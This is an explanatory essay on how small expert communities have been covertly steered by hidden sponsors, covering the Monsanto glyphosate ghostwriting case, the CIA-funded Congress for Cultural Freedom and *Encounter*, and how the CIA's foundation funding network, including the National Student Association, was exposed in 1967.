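# How small expert communities have been covertly steered, and what has protected them

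## What covert steering is and why small expert communities are exposed to it

Covert steering means changing what a community of experts studies, believes or recommends while hiding who is doing it or why. Both governments and companies have done it. The sponsor is the state, company or donor behind the steering. Experts are witting if they know who the real sponsor is, and unwitting if they don't.

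A case from toxicology shows the basic pattern. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The review, signed by three scientists from outside the company, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee proposed that company staff write a new paper while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names", and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. The journal retracted the review in November 2025, after 614 citations, as Retraction Watch reported in *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). According to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025),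 Monsanto officials celebrated when the paper came out, and its seemingly independent authors gave it added validity.

Monsanto could have published the same text under its own name. Toxicologists would then have read it as open advocacy, a manufacturer's case for its product. Lobbyists who declare their clients, foundations that announce their grants and colleagues who argue for a view they hold all change what experts think, sometimes far more than covert steering does. Steering is covert when the experts, or the people who rely on them, cannot take the source into account because they do not know it. Whether steering is covert does not depend on whether the conclusion is true or the effect harmful, since a company can lobby openly for a falsehood and a hidden sponsor can push a correct conclusion.

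The definition includes "or why" because a government agency may sit on a technical committee under its own name and still hide its reason for favouring a particular design. Other cases are borderline. In *Foundation Networks and American Hegemony*, the political scientist Inderjeet Parmar describes the Yale Institute of International Studies, which helped to establish international relations as an academic discipline with Rockefeller money. The institute's reputation for independence lent weight to its views, while its links with the foundation and the American state received little public acknowledgement. This didn't require anyone to lie, but readers who thought the institute was disinterested were missing something relevant. Such silence starts to become concealment when somebody maintains it on purpose.

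### Why officials listen to experts

Steering a circle of experts is worth the trouble only if somebody acts on their advice. The standard account of why governments do so comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas calls such a circle an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

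- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes;
- tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge;
- a policy aim, to which they apply their competence in the belief that human welfare will gain.

Haas's examples of epistemic communities include the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer. They thought the layer worth protecting, believed that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying it, judged evidence by the standards of atmospheric science, and wanted governments to control the chemicals. An interest group may share the same values and aim, but Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if they meet anomalies that undermine their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Members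 of a profession share methods but not an aim. Economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians who pursue a common set of projects may form an epistemic community.

Officials turn to such people under uncertainty, by which Haas means that they lack either adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge needed to judge the likely results of different choices. Often they notice this only in a crisis, when established procedures may break down and leaders may be unable to tell who their allies are or even where their own interests lie. Experts can then explain cause and effect, show how issues affect one another, help a government work out what it wants, and draft the policy. Haas also recognizes that some officials only want experts to justify a decision they have already made or share the blame if it goes wrong.

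The experts do not take the final decision, but they can narrow the list from which officials choose by ruling some options unworkable. This is a good stage for a hidden sponsor to intervene, since the sponsor does not have to argue against an option that never reaches the minister. Officials are also badly equipped to notice anything wrong at this stage, because they asked for advice on a matter they could not judge themselves. Haas says the approach concerns the political influence of these communities and not the correctness of their advice, so on this view consensual knowledge need not be true.

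Later scholars have applied the concept widely, and Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, uses it to analyse the AI safety movement. It has also drawn much criticism. David Toke objected that Haas overstates experts' influence over decision-makers and understates that of interest groups and social movements. Claire Dunlop, in *Epistemic Communities*, replied that Toke was right about the difficult relationship between experts and other groups, but argued that he had misread Haas as treating the experts' knowledge as superior. Ronald Krebs asked whether members might simply be pursuing their own careers or their countries' interests, an objection Cross (2013) records in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, a survey of the debate.

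For the study of covert steering, the main weakness of Haas's account is that he says little about who funds and selects the experts. He acknowledges that scientists inside a bureaucracy are not immune to institutional pressure, but the communities he describes mostly form by themselves, out of shared conviction, and then wait for officials to consult them. Parmar complains that the concept contains "no general theory of power or the state", and offers the history of the Carnegie, Ford and Rockefeller foundations as a corrective. The foundations paid for research and for the professional societies, conferences and journals through which scholars make careers. Parmar argues that as people rise through such a structure, radically different thinking becomes less likely, without anybody having to forbid it.

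In *Epistemic communities and two goals of delegation*, Dunlop (2010) distinguishes the self-formed expert communities that Haas had in mind from "governmental" ones, whose members decision-makers pick and whose daily work they closely control. The study compares two scientific working groups that advised the European Commission on growth hormones in meat. As Dunlop expected, a group with little autonomy served the Commission's policy preferences more efficiently. Dunlop had also expected independence to make a policy credible, but in this case credibility came from choosing experts whose values the wider society accepted. This is only one case, but if the finding holds more generally, a sponsor who chooses agreeable experts need not lose much credibility by it.

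### Money, people, evidence and venues

Sponsors have four main channels into an expert community, and a single operation may use several of them.

Money is the most familiar means of covert steering. A sponsor can stay hidden by paying through a front organisation, which looks independent but which the sponsor set up or runs, or through a pass-through foundation, which hands on the sponsor's money as if it were its own grant. The recipients don't need to change their opinions. If the money goes to people who already hold views the sponsor favours, they hire more assistants, publish more and train more students than their rivals, and the balance of the field shifts even though everyone in it remains sincere.

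A sponsor can also steer a community through people, even without giving a grant. It may recruit established experts to lend their names, as the Monsanto email proposed, or help a sympathetic candidate get onto an advisory panel. It may also send in somebody of its own. In the extreme case it uses a sock puppet, an invented identity under which it does useful work until the others trust it.

Sponsors can steer experts by controlling which evidence they see. The crude methods are well documented. Krimsky (2018) reviews what lawsuits over lead, asbestos, tobacco and pharmaceuticals revealed, and lists ghost-written articles, withheld health findings and contract research companies that firms hired to invalidate toxicology studies. Selective sharing is subtler because the sponsor passes on only genuine results and leaves out those that do not suit it, so a reader who checks each result will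 find nothing wrong.

Journals, conferences and standards bodies are the venues where a community settles what it collectively accepts. A sponsor can influence many experts there without persuading each one. The sociologist David Demortain (2017) argues that an epistemic community is less a cohesive group than a label for loose sets of experts who circulate knowledge and control its circulation. If that is even partly right, whoever gains control of the circulation of knowledge also gains much of the community's authority. Standards are the clearest example, since engineers who adopt one usually have neither the time nor the mathematics to check the reasoning behind it.

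### Why small size matters

All four channels work better on a small community. A grant that pays for three researchers makes no visible difference to a discipline of ten thousand, but it pays for a tenth of a field of thirty. Where there are only two or three funders, a researcher who loses the favour of one has few others to turn to, and researchers know this without being told. Prestige adds to the effect of money. Parmar found that relatively small foundation grants for area studies at Harvard, Columbia and Chicago had powerful multiplier effects, because other universities then put their own money into similar programmes.

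Small fields also have few venues, and the same people tend to run and publish in them. The dispute over a retracted glyphosate review is an example. In July 2026, 66 scientists published an editorial, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), demanding that the journal reverse its retraction. The signatories include a former editor-in chief of that journal and the current and previous editors-in-chief of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. The editorial relies on two later reviews from *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, and the lead author of one of them also signed it. Everyone signed openly, so this is not covert steering, but it shows how few people a sponsor might need to know to reach the people who wrote, edited and defended a body of work.

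Small expert communities rely on personal acquaintance for much of what larger fields do through formal checks. Haas regards the informal ties within an epistemic community as a strength because members compare information, find moral support for unpopular beliefs, and are less likely to recant beliefs their colleagues share. The same ties would protect a belief that a sponsor had planted. Cross hypothesizes that cohesive communities persuade governments better than divided ones, and that strong social bonds can help a group overcome substantive disagreements. A sponsor may therefore need to win over only a few respected members, because the others will defer to them or stay silent for the sake of unity. Network simulations of researchers who learn from one another's results have since examined how large such effects can be.

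Small size also has an advantage, because strangers stand out and colleagues can call one another to ask where a grant came from. It is hard to say how often this stops a sponsor, since steering that fails early leaves little trace. It also doesn't help much when the sponsor works through someone everyone already trusts.

### What would count as evidence

Hidden influence is easy to allege and hard to disprove, so a claim of covert steering should show that there was a hidden sponsor, that the sponsor intended to influence what the experts said, and that the experts' output changed as a result. Even the glyphosate case, which is unusually well documented, meets some of these requirements better than others.

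The concealment is partly in dispute. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, points out that the review's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists and named several who had given "scientific support". According to the magazine Undark (2026), Bayer maintains that their part "did not rise to the level of authorship". New York Medical College, where the surviving author Gary Williams worked, found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers. The email suggests otherwise, and thanking a company's scientists for their help does not tell readers that they wrote the text. The review therefore disclosed the company's involvement but probably not its extent. The intent is clearer, because the employee described the arrangement and gave saving money as a reason for it. Evidence of this quality is usually available only because a court compelled a company to hand over its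 files.

It is difficult to show whether Monsanto's contributions changed the review's conclusions. Borgert and colleagues stress that the retraction notice identifies no error of method. They say that the studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, who had not released them, and that later reviewers with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. They also cite the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's food risk assessor, which stated in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have altered its assessment. According to a summary by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026), the retraction notice says it is unclear how far Monsanto's contributions influenced the authors' conclusions.

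This is a serious defence, though its weakest part is the appeal to later reviews. The Monsanto email had suggested Helmut Greim, lead author of one of those reviews, as a possible named author of the new paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). This does not show that Greim agreed to anything, but it does make his review a poor independent check. The editorial also states that modern regulators do not rely on secondary reviews. Yet the US Environmental Protection Agency knew for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten an influential 2013 paper and kept relying on it, according to an agency memo obtained by the magazine *Mother Jones* and described in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026). The European statement is harder to dismiss, although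 an agency has its own reasons to defend its assessment.

There is better evidence of an effect on what officials cited. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, who requested the retraction, write in Undark (2025) that public health bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited the review without caveats even after 2017. Kaurov told the Science Media Centre, in *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, that New Zealand's health service used it in guidance on agrichemical exposure as late as 2024. But these citations don't show that officials would have given different advice without the review. To show that, one would need to know what they would have read instead.

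In almost every case, steering is hard to prove because nobody can observe the field as it would have been without the sponsor. Sponsors prefer experts who already agree with them, and these experts can truthfully say that nobody told them what to think. A sponsor's intentions may survive in memos and emails, but a change in an expert's mind leaves no such record. Stronger proof requires comparing successive drafts to see what the sponsor altered, a technical standard with the version its designers first proposed, or the findings of paid researchers with those of unpaid researchers who asked the same question.

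## The Congress for Cultural Freedom: secret state money for intellectuals, 1950–1967

The Congress for Cultural Freedom was an international association of anti-Communist writers, scholars and artists. The CIA created it in 1950 and provided most of its budget until 1966, and a CIA agent ran its head office. Few members officially knew this. The members, who included poets and composers, were a looser group than the epistemic communities Haas described, and they dealt mostly in political and cultural opinion. Still, few cases show in such detail how a state can secretly fund an intellectual movement, though historians disagree about how much the money changed.

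The fullest account from inside the CIA is Michael Warner's *Hearts and Minds* (1999). Warner was deputy chief of the agency's history staff and wrote it as a secret study, which has since been released with many passages blacked out. An earlier article, *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*, is an extract from the draft.

### Berlin and the non-Communist left

In March 1949 about 800 literary and artistic figures met at the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York to call for peace with Stalin. The meeting was one of a series that Moscow sponsored. Sidney Hook, a philosopher and fierce ex-Communist, gathered a group of liberals and socialists who asked the Soviet delegates embarrassing questions and held a rally nearby. Newspapers covered the group widely, which impressed Frank Wisner, head of the CIA's new covert action arm, the Office of Policy Coordination. A month later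 his office secretly paid for German, Italian and American delegates, including Hook, to attend a counter-conference in Paris. The Paris conference disappointed Washington, which thought the French organisers too anti-American.

Several people then thought of holding a better conference in West Berlin. One was Melvin Lasky, a young American who edited a magazine for the US occupation government in Germany. Another was Michael Josselson, a cultural officer in the same government who spoke four languages. Josselson joined Wisner's office in 1949 and sent it a proposal. The ex-Communist Ruth Fischer had earlier planned an openly political gathering that would give "the Politburo hell", but Josselson wanted a cultural one. The organisers would pick guests for their political outlook, reputation and popularity in Germany, and a permanent committee might follow. Wisner approved the plan in April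 1950 with a budget of $50,000.

The Congress opened on 26 June 1950, the day after news arrived that North Korea had invaded the South. Almost 200 delegates took part, and 15,000 Berliners came to the closing rally, where the novelist Arthur Koestler read out a manifesto. Koestler had once helped to manage front organisations for Moscow, and he did not know that he was now helping the CIA to start one.

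Wisner was delighted with the event but furious that Lasky, an employee of the American government, had made himself its general secretary. This made it easy for hostile journalists to call the event official propaganda. Josselson protested that nobody else could have attracted so many delegates. Wisner replied that the money would stop unless Lasky went, and Lasky went. Wisner had no quarrel with Lasky's opinions and removed him to keep the CIA's funding secret. As far as the CIA was concerned, Lasky did not know that it was the sponsor ordering his removal.

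In November 1950 the Congress became a permanent body with headquarters in Paris, and Josselson became its Administrative Secretary, a post he held for the next 16 years. The visible authority was a seven-member executive committee that included Koestler, the Italian novelist Ignazio Silone and the English poet Stephen Spender, but Josselson ran the day-to-day work and dealt with the funders. Warner believes that only one committee member, the American trade union representative Irving Brown, knew about the secret state funding.

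According to a statement of purpose in the CIA's files, the aim was to rally "left-wing intellectuals" to defend a free society and expose totalitarian abuses. This was part of a wider strategy to support what officials called the non-Communist left. Communism appealed most strongly to people who already wanted social reform, and they were more likely to listen to a socialist who had broken with Moscow than to a banker. Wisner also wanted to convince Europeans that America was not a cultural desert. By the mid-1950s, the stated aim in the annual funding request was to win over the free world's intellectuals as a "strategic asset" against the Soviet Union.

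The CIA kept its role secret for two reasons. European intellectuals would have given little credit to a conference openly sponsored by the American government. At home, the Truman administration was already under attack for being soft on Communism, and officials did not want politicians and voters to see them sponsoring a group of former Communists.

### Magazines, festivals and national committees

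By its tenth anniversary in 1960 the Congress had member committees in 19 countries. It published six major journals and had official links with ten more. It ran a news service and seminars, and held dozens of conferences over its lifetime. In 1952 it put on a festival of twentieth-century arts in Paris, with music by Prokofiev and Shostakovich that Stalin had banned. One critic called the festival "an extremely popular fiasco". In 1957, less than a year after Soviet troops invaded Hungary, the Congress helped to send John Steinbeck, Ralph Ellison and other American novelists to a writers' conference in Tokyo. It took credit for weakening neutralism among Japanese intellectuals.

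The Congress's showpiece was *Encounter*, a London monthly that Spender and the American writer Irving Kristol launched in October 1953. It published Bertrand Russell, W. H. Auden and Isaiah Berlin, and its circulation peaked at around 30,000. Its politics were those of the right wing of the British Labour Party. Most of the other magazines did much worse. In a Los Angeles Review of Books article on a collection of 15 studies of them, the historian Patrick Iber concludes that they were generally badly managed and could not have survived without subsidy. The better ones of the 1960s, such as *Transition* in Uganda and *Mundo Nuevo*, published in Paris for Latin American readers, printed important fiction by Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o and Gabriel García Márquez, but it is less clear that they served the Congress's political ends.

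### How the money reached *Encounter*

In its first covert subsidies, the CIA sometimes had an officer or agent hand over the money and say it came from an anonymous donor. *Trial and Error*, Warner's chapter on the funding network, explains that this soon stopped working because the sums were too large to attribute plausibly to one unnamed donor, and an organisation that spends heavily every year needs a source it can name when people ask. The CIA therefore created its own charitable foundations.

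The most important pass-through foundation for the Congress was the Farfield Foundation. The CIA sent it money, at least some of it through another foundation, as reporters discovered when the network collapsed in 1967. Farfield then gave the money away in its own name, so the editors of *Encounter* saw only its grants, which covered the magazine's losses of about $40,000 a year.

In a letter of April 1967, Kristol explained why he had believed Farfield was a genuine patron. Its head, Julius Fleischmann, was a real millionaire who was "very much in evidence, yacht and all". Kristol had met the other trustees at a cocktail party in London and could see they were very rich. The foundation also funded other cultural causes, including a Shakespeare festival in Connecticut, and $40,000 a year seemed to him a modest sum even for a small foundation.

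These were sensible reasons. Somebody checking a donor in the 1950s might well have asked whether the person existed, could afford the gift and gave to similar things, and Farfield passed on every count. But the deception lay in the source of Farfield's own money, which these questions did not cover and an editor had no means of seeing. Kristol had also heard rumours about the government, and dismissed them on reasonable but mistaken grounds. He thought the CIA concentrated on espionage, and he could not imagine the conservative Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, financing a group of social democrats.

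### Rumours and tactful silence

Rumours of secret American backing had circulated from the start. In 1950 an East German official called the Berlin delegates "American secret police", and West Berliners unsympathetic to the Communists also talked of secret American funds. The Congress's Secretary General, the composer Nicolas Nabokov, warned a colleague in 1951 that English thinkers suspected a half-clandestine American operation. By late 1953 people in England took it for granted that some American source was paying for *Encounter*.

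Few members tried to find out which Americans were funding the Congress. Walter Laqueur, who co-edited its journal *Soviet Survey*, recalled that he did not know and did not "try very hard to find out". The question did not seem critical to him at the height of the Cold War. The critic Norman Podhoretz, a candidate for an editorship at *Encounter* in 1958, had heard that the money came from the State Department or the CIA, but thought this was a romantic fantasy. He also reasoned that asking was useless, since anybody who knew would have to deny it. Looking back, he was not sure that knowing the truth would have made him refuse the job.

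Some members of the American branch had better clues. When it ran short of money, its chairman, the socialist Norman Thomas, told a meeting that he would "phone Allen", meaning Allen Dulles of the CIA. The money arrived, and nobody protested. *When Giants Walked the Land* quotes a later admission by Diana Trilling, a critic on the board, that they had strongly suspected Farfield of being a filter for government money. Hook and two others did write to Fleischmann about the rumours, but he told them nothing. CIA officers had briefed Hook on the agency's interest in 1952, so unless he wrote the letter before then, he already knew the answer.

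"Unwitting" covered a wide range of states of mind, from Kristol's honest disbelief to something close to a decision not to look. Warner calls many of the prominent figures "technically unwitting". He adds that unwitting Americans made effective agents for the CIA because their support for the Congress looked spontaneous and sincere. It usually was sincere. They also had a practical reason not to ask questions, since anyone who established the truth would have had to resign, expose the Congress or join in the deception.

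### Steering in practice

The CIA steered intellectuals mainly by choosing whom to fund. It found people who already wanted to fight Stalinism and made sure they had money, so it seldom needed to tell anybody what to write. In Warner's words, "No coercion was involved or necessary". The people it funded could now travel, edit magazines and pay contributors, while neutralists who thought both superpowers dangerous had to find money elsewhere.

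Wisner did intervene directly in a quarrel in New York. The Congress's American branch, the American Committee for Cultural Freedom, had several hundred members whose politics ran from socialist to conservative. In March 1952 they fell out in public over Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing officials and others of Communist sympathies. Some members called him a threat to American freedoms. Others answered that liberals who had coddled Communists in the 1930s had made him possible. Wisner heard about the row from the historian Arthur Schlesinger, his informal contact on the committee, and feared that it would embarrass the Paris office, split the committee and perhaps turn McCarthy against the committee.

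He telephoned Schlesinger and urged him to remind both sides that they were endangering the whole Congress. Schlesinger, who opposed McCarthy himself, promised to get the message across somehow at the April meeting. There Hook and the other leaders worked out a compromise, in which the committee declared that Communism and demagogic anti-Communism fed on each other, and asked McCarthy to apologise for calling one of the critic Edmund Wilson's books pro-Communist.

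This interference was mild, since Wisner asked only for a quieter debate about McCarthy, not for a particular view of him. The committee's leaders also had their own reasons to avoid a split, and it is impossible to tell whether the call changed the wording of the statement. Even so, a secret official had used a private friendship to influence how American citizens debated an American senator. Wisner himself had told his staff in November 1950 that operations must aim at effects abroad and that trying to influence domestic policies was not appropriate.

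It did not work for long either. Later in 1952 Hook agreed with the CIA that the committee should limit its public statements to safe subjects, but two years afterwards the committee helped publish a book accusing McCarthy of imitating the totalitarians he claimed to fight. The book annoyed both wings of the membership. By then Josselson and his superior at the CIA, Cord Meyer, had decided that the committee was too controversial. The agency cut off the committee's funds, and it suspended its activities in January 1957.

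In Paris, Josselson encouraged criticism of the United States. In 1953 the Congress asked President Eisenhower to spare the lives of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom a court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Later one of its committees sent messages against segregation to the governor of Alabama. Josselson held left-wing views and seems to have been sincere, but he also saw that such statements did the Congress no harm and improved its reputation with its "target" audience. The record is therefore hard to interpret, because a magazine that attacks American policy looks free of American control, and that appearance was part of what the sponsor was paying for.

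The best-known dispute at *Encounter* concerned "America! America!", a caustic essay on American culture by the critic Dwight Macdonald. *Encounter* rejected it, but *Tempo presente*, the Congress's Italian magazine, later printed it. Iber says that there are only a handful of documented cases in which Josselson blocked an *Encounter* article. The essay's publication in another Congress magazine suggests that he was protecting one important magazine and did not want to keep an opinion out of all of them, and perhaps could not have done so.

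He interfered far more with *Cuadernos*, the Spanish-language magazine, but achieved little. It defended military coups and even the Spanish conquest, which was unlikely to attract left-leaning Latin Americans. The editor of another journal, *Science and Freedom*, mostly ignored suggestions from Paris, but the journal still lasted seven years. He printed an article that compared the position of academics in Mao's China favourably with that of academics in non-Communist countries.

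### The dispute over its effect

Frances Stonor Saunders's *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999) is the best-known critical account. As Iber summarises it, Saunders argues that the CIA manipulated Cold War culture to the detriment of the left around the world. The handful of blocked articles is weak evidence for this, while the founding of the Congress and the choice of whom to finance are much stronger evidence. A sponsor that has picked the editor and the general outlook has little reason to censor articles, so one would expect few interventions whether the magazine was free or the selection had worked well.

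Peter Coleman, an Australian who later edited the Congress's magazine *Quadrant*, took the opposite side in *The Liberal Conspiracy* (1989), a sympathetic history that stresses the independence of the people involved. Laqueur went further, saying that the Congress's seminars and publications would probably have had less freedom under the big private foundations than under the CIA. Both men had a stake in the answer, but Laqueur has some outside support. Iber reports that the Ford Foundation, which openly paid for most of *Mundo Nuevo*, meddled far more directly than the CIA did. Open funding can be more intrusive than covert funding, though contributors can at least allow for it.

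Hugh Wilford's *The CIA, the British Left and the Cold War* (2003) documents American operations that reached every part of the British left, including covert help for the wing of the Labour Party around its leader, Hugh Gaitskell. But Wilford questions the assumption that the campaign was an immense success. In trade union affairs, the CIA's own American agents had been fighting Communists for longer than the officials who paid them, and they resisted instructions. His later book, *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008), also argues, according to Iber's summary, that the agency's attempts to direct its clients sometimes failed.

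This answers Saunders less fully than it may seem to. Secret money still helps people who pursue their own ends get further, and if the sponsor chose them for those ends, it benefits from their independence. The historian Richard Aldrich, introducing Wilford's 2003 book, says that *Encounter* and the Congress subtly made the British left less socialist and more Atlanticist. The CIA may well have controlled its clients poorly and still influenced the left.

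Warner thinks the Congress deserves some credit for the fact that few serious observers by 1967 still believed that Communism had advanced culture, and for its influence on dissidents behind the Iron Curtain. He judges that this outweighs the damage done by exposure, and notes that no prominent figure suffered much real harm. But he also records that after the exposure the Ugandan authorities jailed the editor of an affiliated journal, and somebody firebombed the house of an affiliated editor in Japan. Presumably he does not count either man as prominent. Warner is well informed but not detached, since he worked for the agency and dedicated the study to Josselson's memory. The Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising also did a good deal to discredit Communism, independently of the Congress.

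Warner is closer to Saunders than his verdict suggests on the narrower question of whether subsidy changes the people who receive it. He allows that the CIA and its clients might have come to share interests by themselves, but says they did not, because the agency secretly encouraged the convergence. He compares this to the uncertainty principle in physics, saying that even an existing organisation changes when a secret service starts to subsidise it.

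Some of the disagreement could be settled. Letters between Paris and the editors show how often Josselson intervened, and the studies that Iber reviewed have largely answered that question. He intervened quite often, frequently without effect, and sometimes made the magazine worse. The effect of choosing whom to fund is harder to establish, because the letters don't cover magazines that never appeared for lack of a patron. This would require comparing magazines that received the money with similar ones that did not, or the same magazine before and after it was funded. The Nigerian journal *Black Orpheus* would be a candidate, since it ran for five years before its first contact with the Congress in 1962. A change in its contributors or politics after that date would support Saunders's view, while continuity would support Coleman and Laqueur's.

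It is also unclear how much the secrecy itself mattered. The US Information Agency openly published *Problems of Communism*, so its readers knew it was a government magazine. It used some of *Encounter*'s writers, and hardly anybody has complained about it since. When *Encounter*'s readers found out about the secret government funding in 1967, about a third of the subscribers left. That loss may be the closest measure of how much the secrecy mattered, though Spender's public resignation that year will have driven some of them away too.

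## How the CIA's foundation network was found out and what the reforms changed

The Farfield Foundation, which covered *Encounter*'s losses, was one part of a much larger network. The CIA passed money through genuine foundations as well as its own until the arrangement was publicly exposed in February 1967. The best measure of the network's size is in *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), a report by Frank Church's Senate committee, which had full access to most of the relevant files. The committee examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 American foundations made between 1963 and 1966, excluding the very large Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations. At least 108 of the grants contained CIA money.

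CIA money went into about 15 per cent of the grants made by smaller American foundations, but the share was higher in some fields. It was nearly half for international activities and more than a third for the physical, life and social sciences. The committee counted grants rather than dollars and did not list the scientific grants, so we can't tell from these figures whether the money affected anyone's research.

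The CIA preferred genuine foundations to its own paper ones for some operations. In a 1966 study, its officers concluded that a real foundation was the best way to hide the source of the money and reassure a funded organisation's members, especially in a democratic organisation, where members and critics might ask questions. Some foundations refused. The president of one in New England told Ramparts, the left-wing magazine whose article *National Student Association and The CIA* (1967) brought the network down, that two men with CIA cards had approached him in 1965. They asked to see his list of grants, said they would gladly support some of the same organisations, and offered to send the money through him. His board voted four to one against, because, he said, "We just did not like the secrecy of it."

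Much of the money went to student groups, unions and associations of journalists or farmers, and some went to scholarship. In 1951, at the request of a senior State Department official, the CIA helped to found a research institute at a major American university, and it continued to fund the institute for more than a decade. The institute was to study political, economic and social change around the world for all the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee did not name the institute or say how many of its researchers knew of the CIA's role.

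### The National Student Association

One recipient, the United States National Student Association, brought about the exposure. It was a confederation of student governments founded in 1947 without CIA help. Its leaders wanted to compete abroad with the International Union of Students, a Communist-controlled group with far more money. The State Department and Congress both turned them down, and in 1952 the State Department sent them to the CIA.

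The association had already taken CIA money once. According to Warner, in 1950 a friend from Harvard and two other men drove its executive secretary to an isolated spot outside Madison, Wisconsin. They told him that "the government" would pay for a delegation to a student congress in Prague, and that the money would seem to come from two wealthy philanthropists. A few weeks later he went to Chicago with a colleague who did not know about the arrangement, and formally asked the philanthropists for a donation.

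Under the permanent arrangement, the CIA paid only for the international side of the association, and only the president and the vice president for international affairs were supposed to know. In practice, some of their staff knew too. Ramparts described how a newcomer found out. A colleague took him to lunch with a former officer of the association who by then worked for the CIA. They told him that his job involved information affecting national security and that he had to sign a secrecy oath before hearing it, which he did.

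When the story broke, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told a House committee that the agency had "simply turned money over to them" and had made no effort to guide its use. The Church Committee found otherwise. It accepted that the CIA had mainly wanted American students to put forward their own ideas abroad, but found that CIA officers had also used the association's summer seminars to spot future leaders and promote their candidacies. The officers sponsored more than 250 students to attend youth festivals in Moscow, Vienna and Helsinki and used them for tasks such as reporting on Soviet and Third World personalities. In 1957 they asked one student to report on Soviet counterintelligence and buy a piece of Soviet equipment.

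Phil Sherburne, president in 1965–66, tested how independently the association could act. According to Ramparts, he cabled the Soviet student union to propose a meeting, and the CIA reprimanded him for not asking first. When he demanded control of the international programmes, the foundations began to delay their grants. His year ended with a deficit of about $35,000, which nobody offered to cover, though friendly foundations and donors had recently paid off an earlier deficit of about $70,000. Ramparts learned most of this secondhand, from a colleague of Sherburne's in whom he had confided.

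The CIA had less control over what the association did at home. The association opposed the Vietnam war and helped create the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a leading civil rights group, while the CIA was paying for the association's work abroad. Some of the association's officers joked that they were running the CIA. Todd Gitlin and Bob Ross, writing from the New Left in 1967, thought this tolerance was itself a tactic that gave radicals small victories and kept them from asking what the association was for. As with *Encounter*, the record would probably look much the same whether they were right or wrong. The evidence of steering is much stronger for the association's international work, where the CIA helped choose the people and could hold up the money.

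### From a tax inquiry to *Ramparts*

A clerical error helped expose the CIA's foundation network. In late 1957 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began to require a detailed return, Form 990-A, from tax-exempt foundations. Each foundation listed its donors and what they had given in a part meant only for the IRS, and its own grants in a part that anyone could ask to see. The instructions were confusing, so accountants often attached both lists to the public part, and clerks filed them without noticing. Soon anyone could look up many donors' names at tax offices around the country.

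The first public disclosure came from Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who was investigating foundations that abused their tax exemption. In August 1964 the Internal Revenue Service told him in confidence that the J. M. Kaplan Fund of New York had passed on money for the CIA. Patman asked the agency for a briefing. A CIA representative answered all but one of his questions and promised more details, but Patman never received them. On 31 August he announced the connection in an open hearing and named eight other bodies that had given money to the Kaplan Fund while the fund was working for the CIA. Ramparts later pointed out that five of the "Patman Eight" were not on the official list of tax-exempt foundations.

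Patman then dropped the subject from the hearings after a closed-door meeting between the committee and officials, according to the newspaper report *How Patman Expose Died* (Burke, 1967). The *New York Times* printed an indignant editorial, but the press did little with the eight names. When the scandal broke, *Time*'s *Pandora's Cashbox* remarked that the clamour in Congress was curiously belated, since Patman had made the method public two and a half years earlier.

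A small Washington organisation called Group Research did use the names. The leaders of the United Auto Workers union sponsored it to investigate conservative and right-wing foundations, and it asked to inspect the tax files of several bodies connected with the CIA. Robert Sherrill drew on its work for an article in *The Nation* in May 1966. The article implied that the American Friends of the Middle East, another subsidised group, had links with the agency, but the investigation had not yet produced a witness.

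The witness was Michael Wood, the student association's fundraiser. He could not understand why his colleagues sent such short and careless proposals to foundations that gave them so much, or why Sherburne dealt with those foundations himself. In March 1966 he threatened to resign unless he could take charge of all the fundraising. Sherburne, who wanted to keep him, told him over lunch that the CIA was funding the association. Wood later lost his job, and that autumn he took a 50-page memorandum to Ramparts. The magazine presented him as a man of conscience, while the CIA's internal history suggests that he was retaliating against the people who had fired him. Whatever his motive, Ramparts could check his story against tax records. It hired researchers to do so, including three Harvard students who traced payments of up to $80,000 a year to the association through a Boston foundation, according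 to The Harvard Crimson.

The Sidney and Esther Rabb Foundation of Boston shows how the checking worked. Sidney Rabb was a businessman, and until 1963 his foundation lived entirely on his own money and gave small sums to local charities. Then its accounts changed, as these figures from Ramparts show:

| Year | Sum received | From | Sum given | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | $25,000 | Price Fund | $25,000 | Operations and Policy Research |
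| 1963 | $15,000 | Price Fund | $15,000 | Farfield Foundation |
| 1964 | $25,000 | Tower Fund | $25,000 | International Development Foundation |
| 1964 | $20,000 | Appalachian Fund | $20,000 | American Society of African Culture |
| 1964 | $6,000 | Price Fund | $6,000 | National Student Association |

In the last row, the Price Fund gave Rabb $6,000, and in the same year Rabb gave the student association $6,000 to help pay off a debt. One such match could be a coincidence, or an ordinary gift that the donor had earmarked. Five in two years are much harder to explain away, particularly in a foundation that had never taken outside money before. (Warner names the Independence Foundation as the source of the $15,000, but agrees about the $6,000.)

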